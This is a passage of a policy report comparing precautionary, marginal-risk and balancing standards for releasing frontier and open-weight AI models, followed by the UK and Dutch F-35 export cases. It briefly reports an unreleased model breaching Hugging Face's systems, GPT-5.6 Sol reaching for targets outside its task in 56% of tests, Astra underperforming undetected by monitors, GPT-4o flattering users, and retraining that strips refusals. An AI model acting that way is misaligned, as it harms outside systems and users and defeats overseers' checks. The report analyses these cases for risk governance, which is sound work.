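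So little has been published about the review's criteria that outsiders can hardly tell whether it uses a precautionary rule, a threshold or a balance of risks and benefits. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review permanent and mandatory, and to ban models that fail it. This would give the government a power that the companies' own frameworks now leave to them.

### The case for precaution

The best argument for precaution is that a delay does little harm compared with a catastrophe. Suppose a model would provide 1 unit of benefit a month over two years, and a catastrophic misuse would do 2,000 units of harm. Delaying release by a month to improve the safeguards loses 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 percentage points. A developer that has just discovered that its model can break into well-protected systems could plausibly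 reduce the risk by much more than that in a month.

The figure for the harm caused by delay is the weak point. If attackers are about to get a similar model from someone else, a month without better tools could do defenders great harm. Early access for defenders reduces this harm, which is a good reason to prefer it to a complete refusal.

Precaution also has to begin before release, because a company that waits for proof of danger before securing its test environment may get that proof from a break-in at another company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI later simulated the kind of test involved, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets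 in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

### Companies that set their own limits

Critics object that a company can move its own limit when the limit becomes inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The 2026 policy does not make that promise unconditionally. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still planning the revision, and it did not mention a new version when it released Astra.

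Companies also decide for themselves whether they have met the limit. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders accept or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

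Companies can reply that some revisions correct mistakes. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger protections, because it no longer thought early forms of this ability required them. A law with the original trigger might have forced the company to spend effort on the wrong danger. Anthropic also publishes its changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can at least see which promises it has dropped.

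That reply justifies revising a threshold when the evidence changes, but not leaving the final decision to a company that earns money from the release. An outside body could also update the limits, and Anthropic itself considers third-party governance the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry. Its current policy requires outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public Risk Report omits important information, although a trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases.

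### Tests that miss danger or overstate it

A test can miss an ability because the testers did not try hard enough. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting better answers, such as letting the model reason step by step. A model may also hide what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, its monitors did not detect the underperformance. This does not show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary tests, where it has no such instruction, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

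Tests can also overstate danger. Someone who writes a better plan for a biological weapon may still fail in the laboratory, so the Opus 4 trial did not measure how many more people could build one. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, might partly have reflected answers it had seen in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and one of Astra's attacks used two previously unknown flaws.

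Defenders of the "cannot rule out" standard can acknowledge both kinds of error and still support it, because a developer can relax unnecessary safeguards later but cannot undo a catastrophe.

As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities, so a standard that requires them to do so may eventually put every leading model over the threshold. Capability tests would then no longer show which models need strong safeguards. The decision would depend on how well the safeguards work, but the frameworks set no measurable limit for this and use phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" instead.

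## Marginal risk as the test for releasing open-weight AI

Under the marginal-risk rule, a developer counts only the harm that releasing a model would add to the harm expected without it. A capability threshold depends instead on what the model can do. Suppose misuse of the AI models already on the internet causes 100 expected deaths a year, and releasing a new model would raise the figure to 101. The new model's marginal risk is 1 death a year, even if it could help an attacker kill thousands. If no comparable model existed and the release would raise the figure from 20 to 101, the same model's marginal risk would be 81 deaths a year.

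### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Threat: name the misuse, the people who would commit it and the resources they have.
2. Existing risk: estimate how much of this misuse happens without open models.
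3. Existing defences: describe how filters, laws and police already limit it.
4. Marginal risk: look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ease of defence: judge how easily society could adapt to the added risk.
6. Uncertainty: state the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its steps for assessing marginal risk to two kinds of misuse. It finds that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images made without consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but the models let non-experts make them of a particular person on an ordinary laptop, and there was no good defence. The paper finds that the added risk was low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

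The second answer was based on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview are now far better at finding flaws, so anyone applying the steps today would have to redo that assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They pointed out that an incomplete study could still be right, but could not show that open models had increased the risk. Nor could it show that they had not. When nobody has measured the difference in risk, a developer following a precautionary rule holds the model back, whereas the marginal-risk rule does not settle what to do.

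Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. It may add more compared with a closed model whose developer blocks the question, but only if the block works. Even a complete assessment would not be enough to decide whether to release a model, because the six steps do not weigh benefits against the added risk or cover harms that nobody has thought of.

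### Meta's frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Meta published its first framework for dangerous models in February 2025. The thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. In its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta added that it would take benefits into account.

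The word "uniquely" makes this an extreme form of the marginal-risk rule. If two downloadable models could each guide an attacker through the same attack, neither would do so uniquely, so on a natural reading both would pass.

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose main test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning that it is a material factor. This test is stricter than the old one because two similar models can both fail it, but the consequences of failing are milder. At the high threshold, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and at the critical threshold, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". In both cases, safeguards must reduce the risk to a moderate level before deployment.

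Meta also chose an unusual baseline that excludes general-purpose AI. Its framework includes a catastrophe only if it is "net new", meaning that attackers could not cause it at the same scale or cost with other existing tools. A rival's release of a model therefore does not change the baseline, though Meta does test comparable models to put its own results in context.

Before an open release, Meta trains the model further on the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. It also tests the safeguards against people who can retrain the model. This test is hard to pass because retraining can remove the safeguards.

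There is less evidence of how Meta has applied its rules to open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta had released its most advanced open models that year without publishing an assessment against its own framework. The 2026 framework requires a report for each major release. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable, but that model was closed and ran inside Meta's own app.

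Meta has since gone back to open releases. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that Meta first wanted to make sure its open versions would not add new levels of safety risk.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least $1 million but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

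Researchers first rewarded an open-weight model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on hacking puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

OpenAI combined a fixed threshold with a marginal test when it assessed gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether a retrained gpt-oss would reach the High threshold in biology or computer security, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

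For the marginal test, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold.

- In biology, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it was a single point ahead. It was generally the best of the open models. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols and clearly beat its open rivals on a new troubleshooting test.
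- In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser.
- In computer security, it scored below o3 on every test. No model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. They retrained gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with, which makes the added risk look larger than it was. Other limits of the study make the risk look smaller. The training dataset was fairly small, and a real attacker might add back some of the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

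METR reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 9 of them, according to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025). OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss ranked against other models, but not how close it came to those thresholds. METR also noted that the test did not cover the case of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result.

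### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling and a smaller version in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it mainly asked whether the two models would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open models. The company also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting them, could make a known danger easier to exploit.

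Thinking Machines ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of the model that complied with harmful requests. None of this showed a meaningful increase in risk over models that people could already download.

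Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five open models: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM 5.2 beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding test listed, which supports the claim that stronger open models already existed. But the comparison has no scores for knowledge of biological weapons or skill at hacking, so readers have to rely on the company's summary for the abilities that matter most.

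Even so, Thinking Machines did more than most developers. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria for evaluations suited to the risks of open weights, and most met none.

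To apply the marginal-risk rule, a developer has to know what existing models can do as well as what its own can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes testing a model after hostile retraining as a crucial step before open release. If rivals skip that step, the developer must either test their models itself or guess what they can do, which is a serious problem for the rule.

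### When a rival releases first

Some companies' policies apply the marginal-risk rule to closed models too. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small.

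Meta may remove a catastrophe from its framework if it no longer meets the criteria. A rival's model should not be enough to justify removal, because the "net new" test leaves out general-purpose AI, but a cheap new tool of another kind could be.

These clauses make sense when the rival's model is just as useful to an attacker, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would then mostly hinder honest users. But suppose the rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. If its model were also more capable, attackers could get help from it that the rival's model could not provide. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI again decides for itself whether the condition is met.

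### The case for counting only the difference

The best argument for the rule is that withholding something already available deprives users of its benefits and protects nobody. In the opening example, suppose the new model also helps medical researchers save 5 lives a year. Withholding it would prevent 1 death but give up those 5 lives. A developer that refused to release any model capable of helping with a massacre would have to accept that result, even though the attackers would use the older models instead.

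Users lose real benefits when developers withhold model weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the studies it reviewed that retrained models or examined their insides needed the weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. Thinking Machines points out that safety researchers learned how easily users can remove a model's refusals only because they could study open weights directly.

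Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made a national version of the argument. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, he called for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported. Meta has an obvious interest in this. The marginal-risk rule supports his argument only where a foreign open model is at least as good as the one an American company would withhold.

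Marginal risk also depends on when a rival will release an equivalent model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Suppose that publishing a closed model's weights would lead to misuse that kills 10 people a month, and that an equivalent open model will arrive in eight months. Publishing now would then lead to 80 deaths before the open model arrives. The developer cannot call the marginal risk zero just because somebody else will catch up. Commey's model of withholding also depends on this point.

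### Ten releases that each add 5%

Several small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any developer breaking the rule. Suppose each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. If ten developers release models one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by about 63%.

| Releases so far | Total risk (100 at the start) | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
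|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, every release passes, but the total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If a developer had released the tenth model first, it would have failed the test by a wide margin, even though the resulting risk would be the same. The rule in effect permits any level of risk, as long as developers approach it gradually enough.

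Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually push the frontier to high or critical levels without any clear jump, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Small steps are also hard to detect. The margin of error on some of their tests was several percentage points, so a real increase could easily look like noise.

The baseline has already changed. None of the three open models that OpenAI used for comparison in August 2025 appears in Inkling's July 2026 table, which lists newer and mostly stronger models. Each company's conclusion may well have been correct, but together the conclusions do not show how much the risk from open models grew in those eleven months.

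One possible solution is a *fixed reference date*. If developers had to compare every model with the world before the first release, the second model would already be just over the 10% limit. Meta's "net new" test is similar, because its baseline is a world without general-purpose AI. But if a reckless company ignores the limit and publishes the tenth model, a careful company with an equivalent model must still withhold it even though this no longer protects anyone, which is the waste the marginal-risk rule was meant to avoid.

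Another option is a *cap on total risk*. With a cap of 125, the first four releases pass because they bring the total to 121.6, but the fifth fails because it would raise the total to 127.6. The fifth developer may fairly complain that its model raises risk by no larger a percentage than the first one did. Somebody also has to measure the total and enforce the cap. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for open releases, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. A company that applies a cap when others don't may lose users to rivals without changing the total much.

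One advantage of a cap over a fixed date is that it allows further releases as defences improve. If companies that sell synthetic DNA checked their customers more carefully, the risk from biological misuse would fall, and developers could release more capable models without raising the total risk.

Defenders of the marginal-risk rule can also reply that the developers in the table left out part of the difference a release makes. If the first release gives other companies a model to build on, and the second therefore arrives six months sooner, the first release caused those six months of extra harm. OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested what their models could do, which is much easier than estimating how a release will affect later ones.

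### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot undo a mistaken release of open weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the earlier one. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from one website alone. Taking down the files can slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, but people can keep and share the copies they have.

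Licences are not much help either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

A closed model is a poor baseline for an open one because its safeguards can be strengthened after release. Suppose a developer publishes weights because a rival's closed model already gives attackers the same help. A month later, the rival strengthens its safeguards. The closed model no longer helps attackers but the open one still does, so the marginal risk, which was zero at release, is now large. A mistaken release also raises the baseline for the next developer, so errors accumulate toward more risk.

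Since nobody can add a filter to a copy of a model on someone else's computer, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. The UK AI Security Institute reports that retraining on a few dozen examples can undo refusal training in minutes. In its work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, leaving dangerous material out of the training data was over ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added later. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, but this seems to have done little, as the model still did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the cut.

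Thinking Machines recommends widening access to a model in stages and releasing the weights openly only if the evidence from the earlier stages supports it. Defenders can use the time before release to prepare, which may reduce the marginal risk of releasing the weights.

### Greenblatt's argument for accepting some deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks an open release can be worthwhile even when its marginal risk is very high. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), he considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that having open models of this kind, rather than only well-protected closed ones, would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation.

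Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths, so his total requires an increase about three times as large or some deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain.

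If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. He tolerates release because he thinks open models reduce a bigger danger, that AI systems eventually take control from humans, by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%.

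If a year of open release caused 100,000 deaths, it would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000, since a 1 in 80,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people equals 100,000 expected deaths. But nobody can measure an effect that small, and open release could instead raise the chance of extinction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights also help outsiders build more powerful AI, which he thinks is probably bad. If this effect even slightly outweighed the reduction, open release would increase the risk of extinction as well as causing the 100,000 deaths.

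He does not campaign for such releases, and he wants companies that make them to at least filter out virology data and push for better checks on DNA orders. He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50% or can survive and copy themselves without human help, and probably also once they can greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons.

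His figure of 100,000 deaths compares having open models of this kind with having none. Once one is available, releasing a second that is no better adds far fewer deaths, so its developer could easily pass a marginal-risk test. Almost all of the deaths are therefore attributable to releasing the first model.

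## Whether benefits may outweigh a clear risk

During the war in Gaza, the British and Dutch governments had to decide whether to keep supplying F-35 parts that could reach Israel. They had nearly the same rule against exports that carried a clear risk of being used in serious violations of international humanitarian law. British ministers found a clear risk but kept supplying the shared stock of parts because they thought stopping would do more harm. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a minister who finds a clear risk may not choose to continue supply. Comparing the two cases comes close to testing a balancing rule against a fixed limit on the same facts.

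### Where the parts go

The eight F-35 partner nations are the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. Israel is one of 12 customers outside the partnership. Factories in the partner nations send components to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, or to the Global Spares Pool, which keeps existing aircraft flying. The US government owns all the spares. The UK is the largest contributor after the United States and the only supplier of many critical parts, including ejection seats and tail sections.

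British officials told the Foreign Secretary that they generally could not determine the end user of a part sent to the spares pool. New aircraft are easier to trace because each one is assembled for a known country. Males and Steyn explain that a new Israeli F-35 certainly contains British components, while a spare that Israel takes from the pool may or may not be British.

Al-Haq, the Palestinian human rights organisation that challenged the British exports, proposed that Britain tell the pool's operators not to send British parts to Israel. Keith Bethell, a senior defence official, replied that such an instruction would need the agreement of all the partners. A lawyer who represented Al-Haq's interests in the secret part of the hearing accepted this. Al-Haq also argued that Britain should have tried to persuade the other partners. The judges, who had seen secret evidence about the discussions,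 concluded that persuasion had no realistic prospect of success.

British ministers therefore had to choose between supplying the whole programme and leaving it. The Dutch government had an easier choice because the Netherlands also distributes parts. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, reports that a warehouse at Woensdrecht is one of three regional stores for American-owned F-35 parts. When a part leaves Woensdrecht for Israel, the destination is known, so the Dutch government can stop that delivery without cutting off anyone else.

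### The British exemption

British officials began reviewing arms licences for Israel on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack. In June 2024 they still advised that Israel was committed to complying with international humanitarian law and that there was no clear risk. They changed their view in July, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. On 29 August the Foreign Secretary advised that there was a clear risk, and called this "the only conclusion available to him".

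On 2 September the trade secretary suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but left others in place, such as those for training aircraft. Officials had advised that a complete suspension would go beyond the clear-risk test and serve as a political signal. It would also have stopped the supply of components for Israel's defences against Iran, Hezbollah and rockets from Gaza.

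Officials gave the UK business secretary two options for F-35 parts. He could apply the export criteria consistently and suspend the licences, or depart from the criteria by announcing an exception to Parliament. He chose the exception, which in principle did not cover parts that officials could identify as going to Israel.

The government's reasons mostly concerned NATO's defence and had little to do with any benefit from arming Israel. F-35s patrol NATO airspace from Iceland to the Black Sea and are an important part of the alliance's defences against Russia. The Defence Secretary advised that a shortage of them would drastically reduce NATO's ability to control the air in a war, leading to a longer ground campaign with much higher casualties. He thought even a brief disruption would weaken American confidence in Britain and give adversaries an opportunity to exploit. Al-Haq did not dispute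 the F-35 programme's importance.

This is a strong example of the case for balancing, because refusal would have harmed people who had nothing to do with Gaza. But most of the benefit came from supplying Norway, Italy and the other users, while the harm came from supplying Israel. These transfers became inseparable because the partners had agreed to run the programme that way. A critic could fairly object that a government should not join an arrangement that prevents it from applying its own limit and then cite that arrangement as its reason for setting the limit aside. That is a good argument for negotiating different terms in the next joint programme, but in September 2024 ministers still had no way to separate the supply to Israel from the rest.

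### Two readings of Article 7 in court

The government defended the exemption under the balancing reading of the Arms Trade Treaty. It argued that suspending the exports posed an immediate danger, while the misuse of British parts was uncertain. It added that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war.

Al-Haq argued that Article 7 prohibits any transfer that is "more likely than not" to lead to a serious violation, which is close to the Swiss reading. On this view NATO's needs are irrelevant once the probability passes 50%. Al-Haq also relied on stricter duties that do not allow weighing benefits against risk, including the duty to prevent genocide and the promise in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for their rules. The government replied that this promise covers people within a state's own jurisdiction and does not oblige Britain to ensure that other countries comply,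 but acknowledged that this might be a minority view.

The ministers found a clear risk that Israel *might* misuse the equipment, but such a risk can exist when the chance of misuse is below 50%. Al-Haq would therefore still have to show, under its reading, that a violation involving the exports was probable. That could depend on whether officials assess a single spare part or years of supply. Under the "substantial risk" reading that New Zealand adopted, the ministers' finding would probably have been enough.

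### The harm that nobody estimated

Al-Haq's most interesting complaint was that the government had assessed only one side in detail. It had described at length what would happen if it suspended the exports, but had found only that there was a clear risk of serious violations, without estimating how many there might be or how grave. Males and Steyn confirmed that the secret evidence contained no such estimate either, but they thought it rational for ministers to conclude that a fuller assessment could not have changed the result.

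Deciding without a precise estimate of the harm can be sound. Suppose that leaving the programme would do 100 units of harm, and that the most harm British parts could plausibly do in Gaza is 20. Officials would not need to know whether the true figure was 2 or 15. If it could be as high as 150, they would need a better estimate before choosing. This method works only if somebody has set an upper limit on the harm, and the judgment mentions no attempt to set one.

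The government did say that Israel could continue the war without F-35s, which is a reason to think the upper limit was low. But this does not show how much harm the aircraft did or how much British parts contributed to it. Officials also had difficulty with the evidence, because much of the information about particular strikes was unreliable or disputed and Israel shared only some of what it knew. They could still have given a rough range with their reasons for it, which would have shown how far the decision depended on guesswork.

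The Court of Appeal put the government's position more strongly when it considered a challenge to Males and Steyn's ruling. Lord Justice Dingemans wrote that ministers could take the view that the need to supply the pool "would always outweigh" the risks, whatever they were. If no amount of harm could change the answer, ministers are applying a fixed rule in favour of supply rather than balancing. Harm is irrelevant under that rule, as benefit is under a threshold. Another appeal judge, Lady Justice Andrews, noted that the government had not claimed that the risks of suspension could never be outweighed. In that case, Britain would withdraw at some level of harm, but the judgments do not identify it.

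### What the English courts decided

On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. The judges declined to decide which reading of Article 7 is correct, whether the exports complied with the treaty or whether Israel had committed genocide. They held that these were not questions for an English court, because Parliament had not made the treaties part of domestic law in the relevant respects and the government's decision concerned defence and foreign relations. If a court could consider the treaties at all, they said, it should ask only whether the government's interpretation was "tenable", and they thought it was.

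Al-Haq had tried to get round this obstacle by relying on the export criteria, which commit the government to respecting its treaty obligations. It argued that if ministers had misread the treaty, they had also misapplied their own policy. The judges answered that the trade secretary had not been applying the policy, because he had openly departed from it. This made his decision harder to challenge than it might have been if he had made a doubtful attempt to follow the criteria. He still needed a good reason for the departure, but the judges gave great weight to his view of what counted as one because the question concerned national security.

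Al-Haq also argued that the Export Control Act 2002 itself limits ministers, because Parliament could not have meant them to license exports that carry a significant risk of facilitating war crimes. The judges rejected this argument. In their view, the legislation lets ministers suspend licences but does not oblige them to do so regardless of the damage to national security.

On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, which left the exemption in place. Lord Justice Dingemans wrote that it is for the executive to decide whether national security should outweigh its own assessment that Israel was not committed to IHL. He also declined to hear the case merely to clarify the law. In January 2025 Mr Justice Chamberlain had excluded from the case Al-Haq's criticism of how officials assessed alleged violations. The courts therefore approved the process ministers followed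 without testing whether the underlying assessment of harm was sound.

### The Dutch general licence

In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence, NL009, for F-35 goods. It had no end date and covered deliveries from Woensdrecht to Israel. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, explain that under Article 8 its use could be stopped on foreign policy or security grounds. After the war began, the minister reviewed those grounds and found no reason to intervene. Ministers defended that decision in November 2023 in written answers to the lower house of parliament, *Tweede Kamer's Vragen van het lid Jasper van Dijk (2023)*.

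Three organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, sued to stop the deliveries of F-35 parts to Israel. They lost in December 2023 but won on appeal on 12 February 2024. The appeal court itself found a clear risk, on the grounds that Israel took too little account of how its attacks affected civilians. It gave the government seven days to stop the exports.

The government complied but appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the deliveries were lawful and that foreign policy was for the state to determine (Government of the Netherlands, *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts*, 2024). The responsible minister, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, added that the country had agreements to deliver parts and had to remain a "reliable partner" (JURIST, *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts*, 2024). British ministers had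 much the same concern, although the Dutch order covered only one customer.

The appeal court's ban allowed for a change of circumstances. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024) that April, the government explained that it could not simply resume deliveries to help Israel defend itself against attack. However, the appeal court had accepted that if a wider regional war broke out, the state could in principle issue a new licence with a condition for Israel to meet. A fixed limit can therefore accommodate some legitimate needs, if the end use is restricted enough that the risk is no longer clear. Such a condition would be hard to check for aircraft parts, because the same F-35 can be used both to defend Israel and to bomb Gaza.

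### The Supreme Court's order

On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) held that a minister need not reassess a licence when circumstances change. But a minister who chooses to do so, as this one had, must apply the clear-risk criterion and may no longer allow the licence to be used if the risk is clear. The Supreme Court also held that the appeal court should not have judged the risk itself. It ordered the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks and left the existing ban in force until then.

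The Dutch government welcomed the ruling as confirmation that foreign policy decisions belong to ministers, subject to control by parliament. In a letter to parliament three days later, *Tweede Kamer's Wapenexportbeleid (2025)*, it also acknowledged that wider foreign policy interests could not be considered in the test. It still worried that other countries might see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner, but kept that concern separate from the reassessment. A British minister with the same worry had been free to grant an exemption for that reason.

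Israel and Hamas agreed a ceasefire on 10 October, and the government carried out its reassessment on 13 November and kept the ban. In its letter to the Tweede Kamer the next day, it called the ceasefire fragile and said that one month was too short to judge whether it would last. In *PAX's Crucial victory*, PAX celebrated the decision as recognition that a clear risk remained. The government did not say this in its letter, which is at least as consistent with a precautionary approach, in which ministers keep a restriction because they are not yet sure that the danger has passed.

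Parliament could not settle the point by reading the assessment, because ministers refused an MP's request for it. They said it contained sensitive information that could damage relations with other countries (*Tweede Kamer's Vragen van het lid Teunissen (2025)*). Ministers reassessed the exports again in mid-May 2026, kept the ban and scheduled another review within six months (*Government of the Netherlands' Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026 (2026)*).

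### Parts that reach Israel through other countries

The Dutch ban covers exports with Israel as the final destination. A Dutch company can still send a component to the United States, where a factory may build it into an aircraft for Israel. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that when such a part leaves the Netherlands, nobody knows which air force will receive it, and that several years may pass before the finished aircraft is delivered. If there is no known end user, officials assess the country that receives the part, provided it is an EU or NATO member or one of four other close partners. In this case, they assess the risk of misuse by the United States.

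Campaigners had also challenged these indirect exports, but a district court in The Hague allowed them to continue in July 2024, as ministers later confirmed to the Dutch House of Representatives. British officials noted at the time that the Dutch government treated the place where the goods were produced as the end user, rather than the place where they were used.

There are reasonable arguments for this practice. Officials cannot assess an air force they cannot identify, and the United States makes its own decision before it delivers an aircraft. But the clear-risk test covers how the equipment *might* be used, and officials know that some F-35s go to Israel, even if they don't know where a particular component will end up. By assessing only the first country, the Dutch government keeps a strict limit and avoids the choice that forced British ministers to set theirs aside.

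Males and Steyn observed that the Dutch seemed to restrict indirect exports no more than the British did, so the two countries differed less in practice than the legal arguments suggest.

| | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who found a clear risk? | Ministers | The appeal court, which the Supreme Court said should have left the question to the minister |
| Can wider benefits justify supply despite a clear risk? | Yes, through an announced exemption | No |
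| F-35 parts known to be going to Israel | Stopped, in principle | Stopped |
| F-35 parts that may reach Israel through others | Allowed | Allowed |

The Netherlands stopped deliveries to one customer at the last step and kept supplying everyone else, whereas British ministers were considering whether to stop supplying the entire programme. The Dutch ban therefore does not show that the British warnings were exaggerated.

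### A limit that ministers may set aside

A limit with an exemption for important cases still weighs harm against benefit, but it usually requires a larger benefit than a direct comparison would. Suppose an export carries a clear risk and an expected harm of 10. If ministers grant an exemption only when the benefit is at least five times the harm, the export needs a benefit of at least 50, whereas under a direct comparison it would need only more than 10.

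| Benefit of supplying | Balancing rule | Fixed limit with exemption | Fixed limit without exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 20 | Supply | Refuse | Refuse |
| 100 | Supply | Supply | Refuse |

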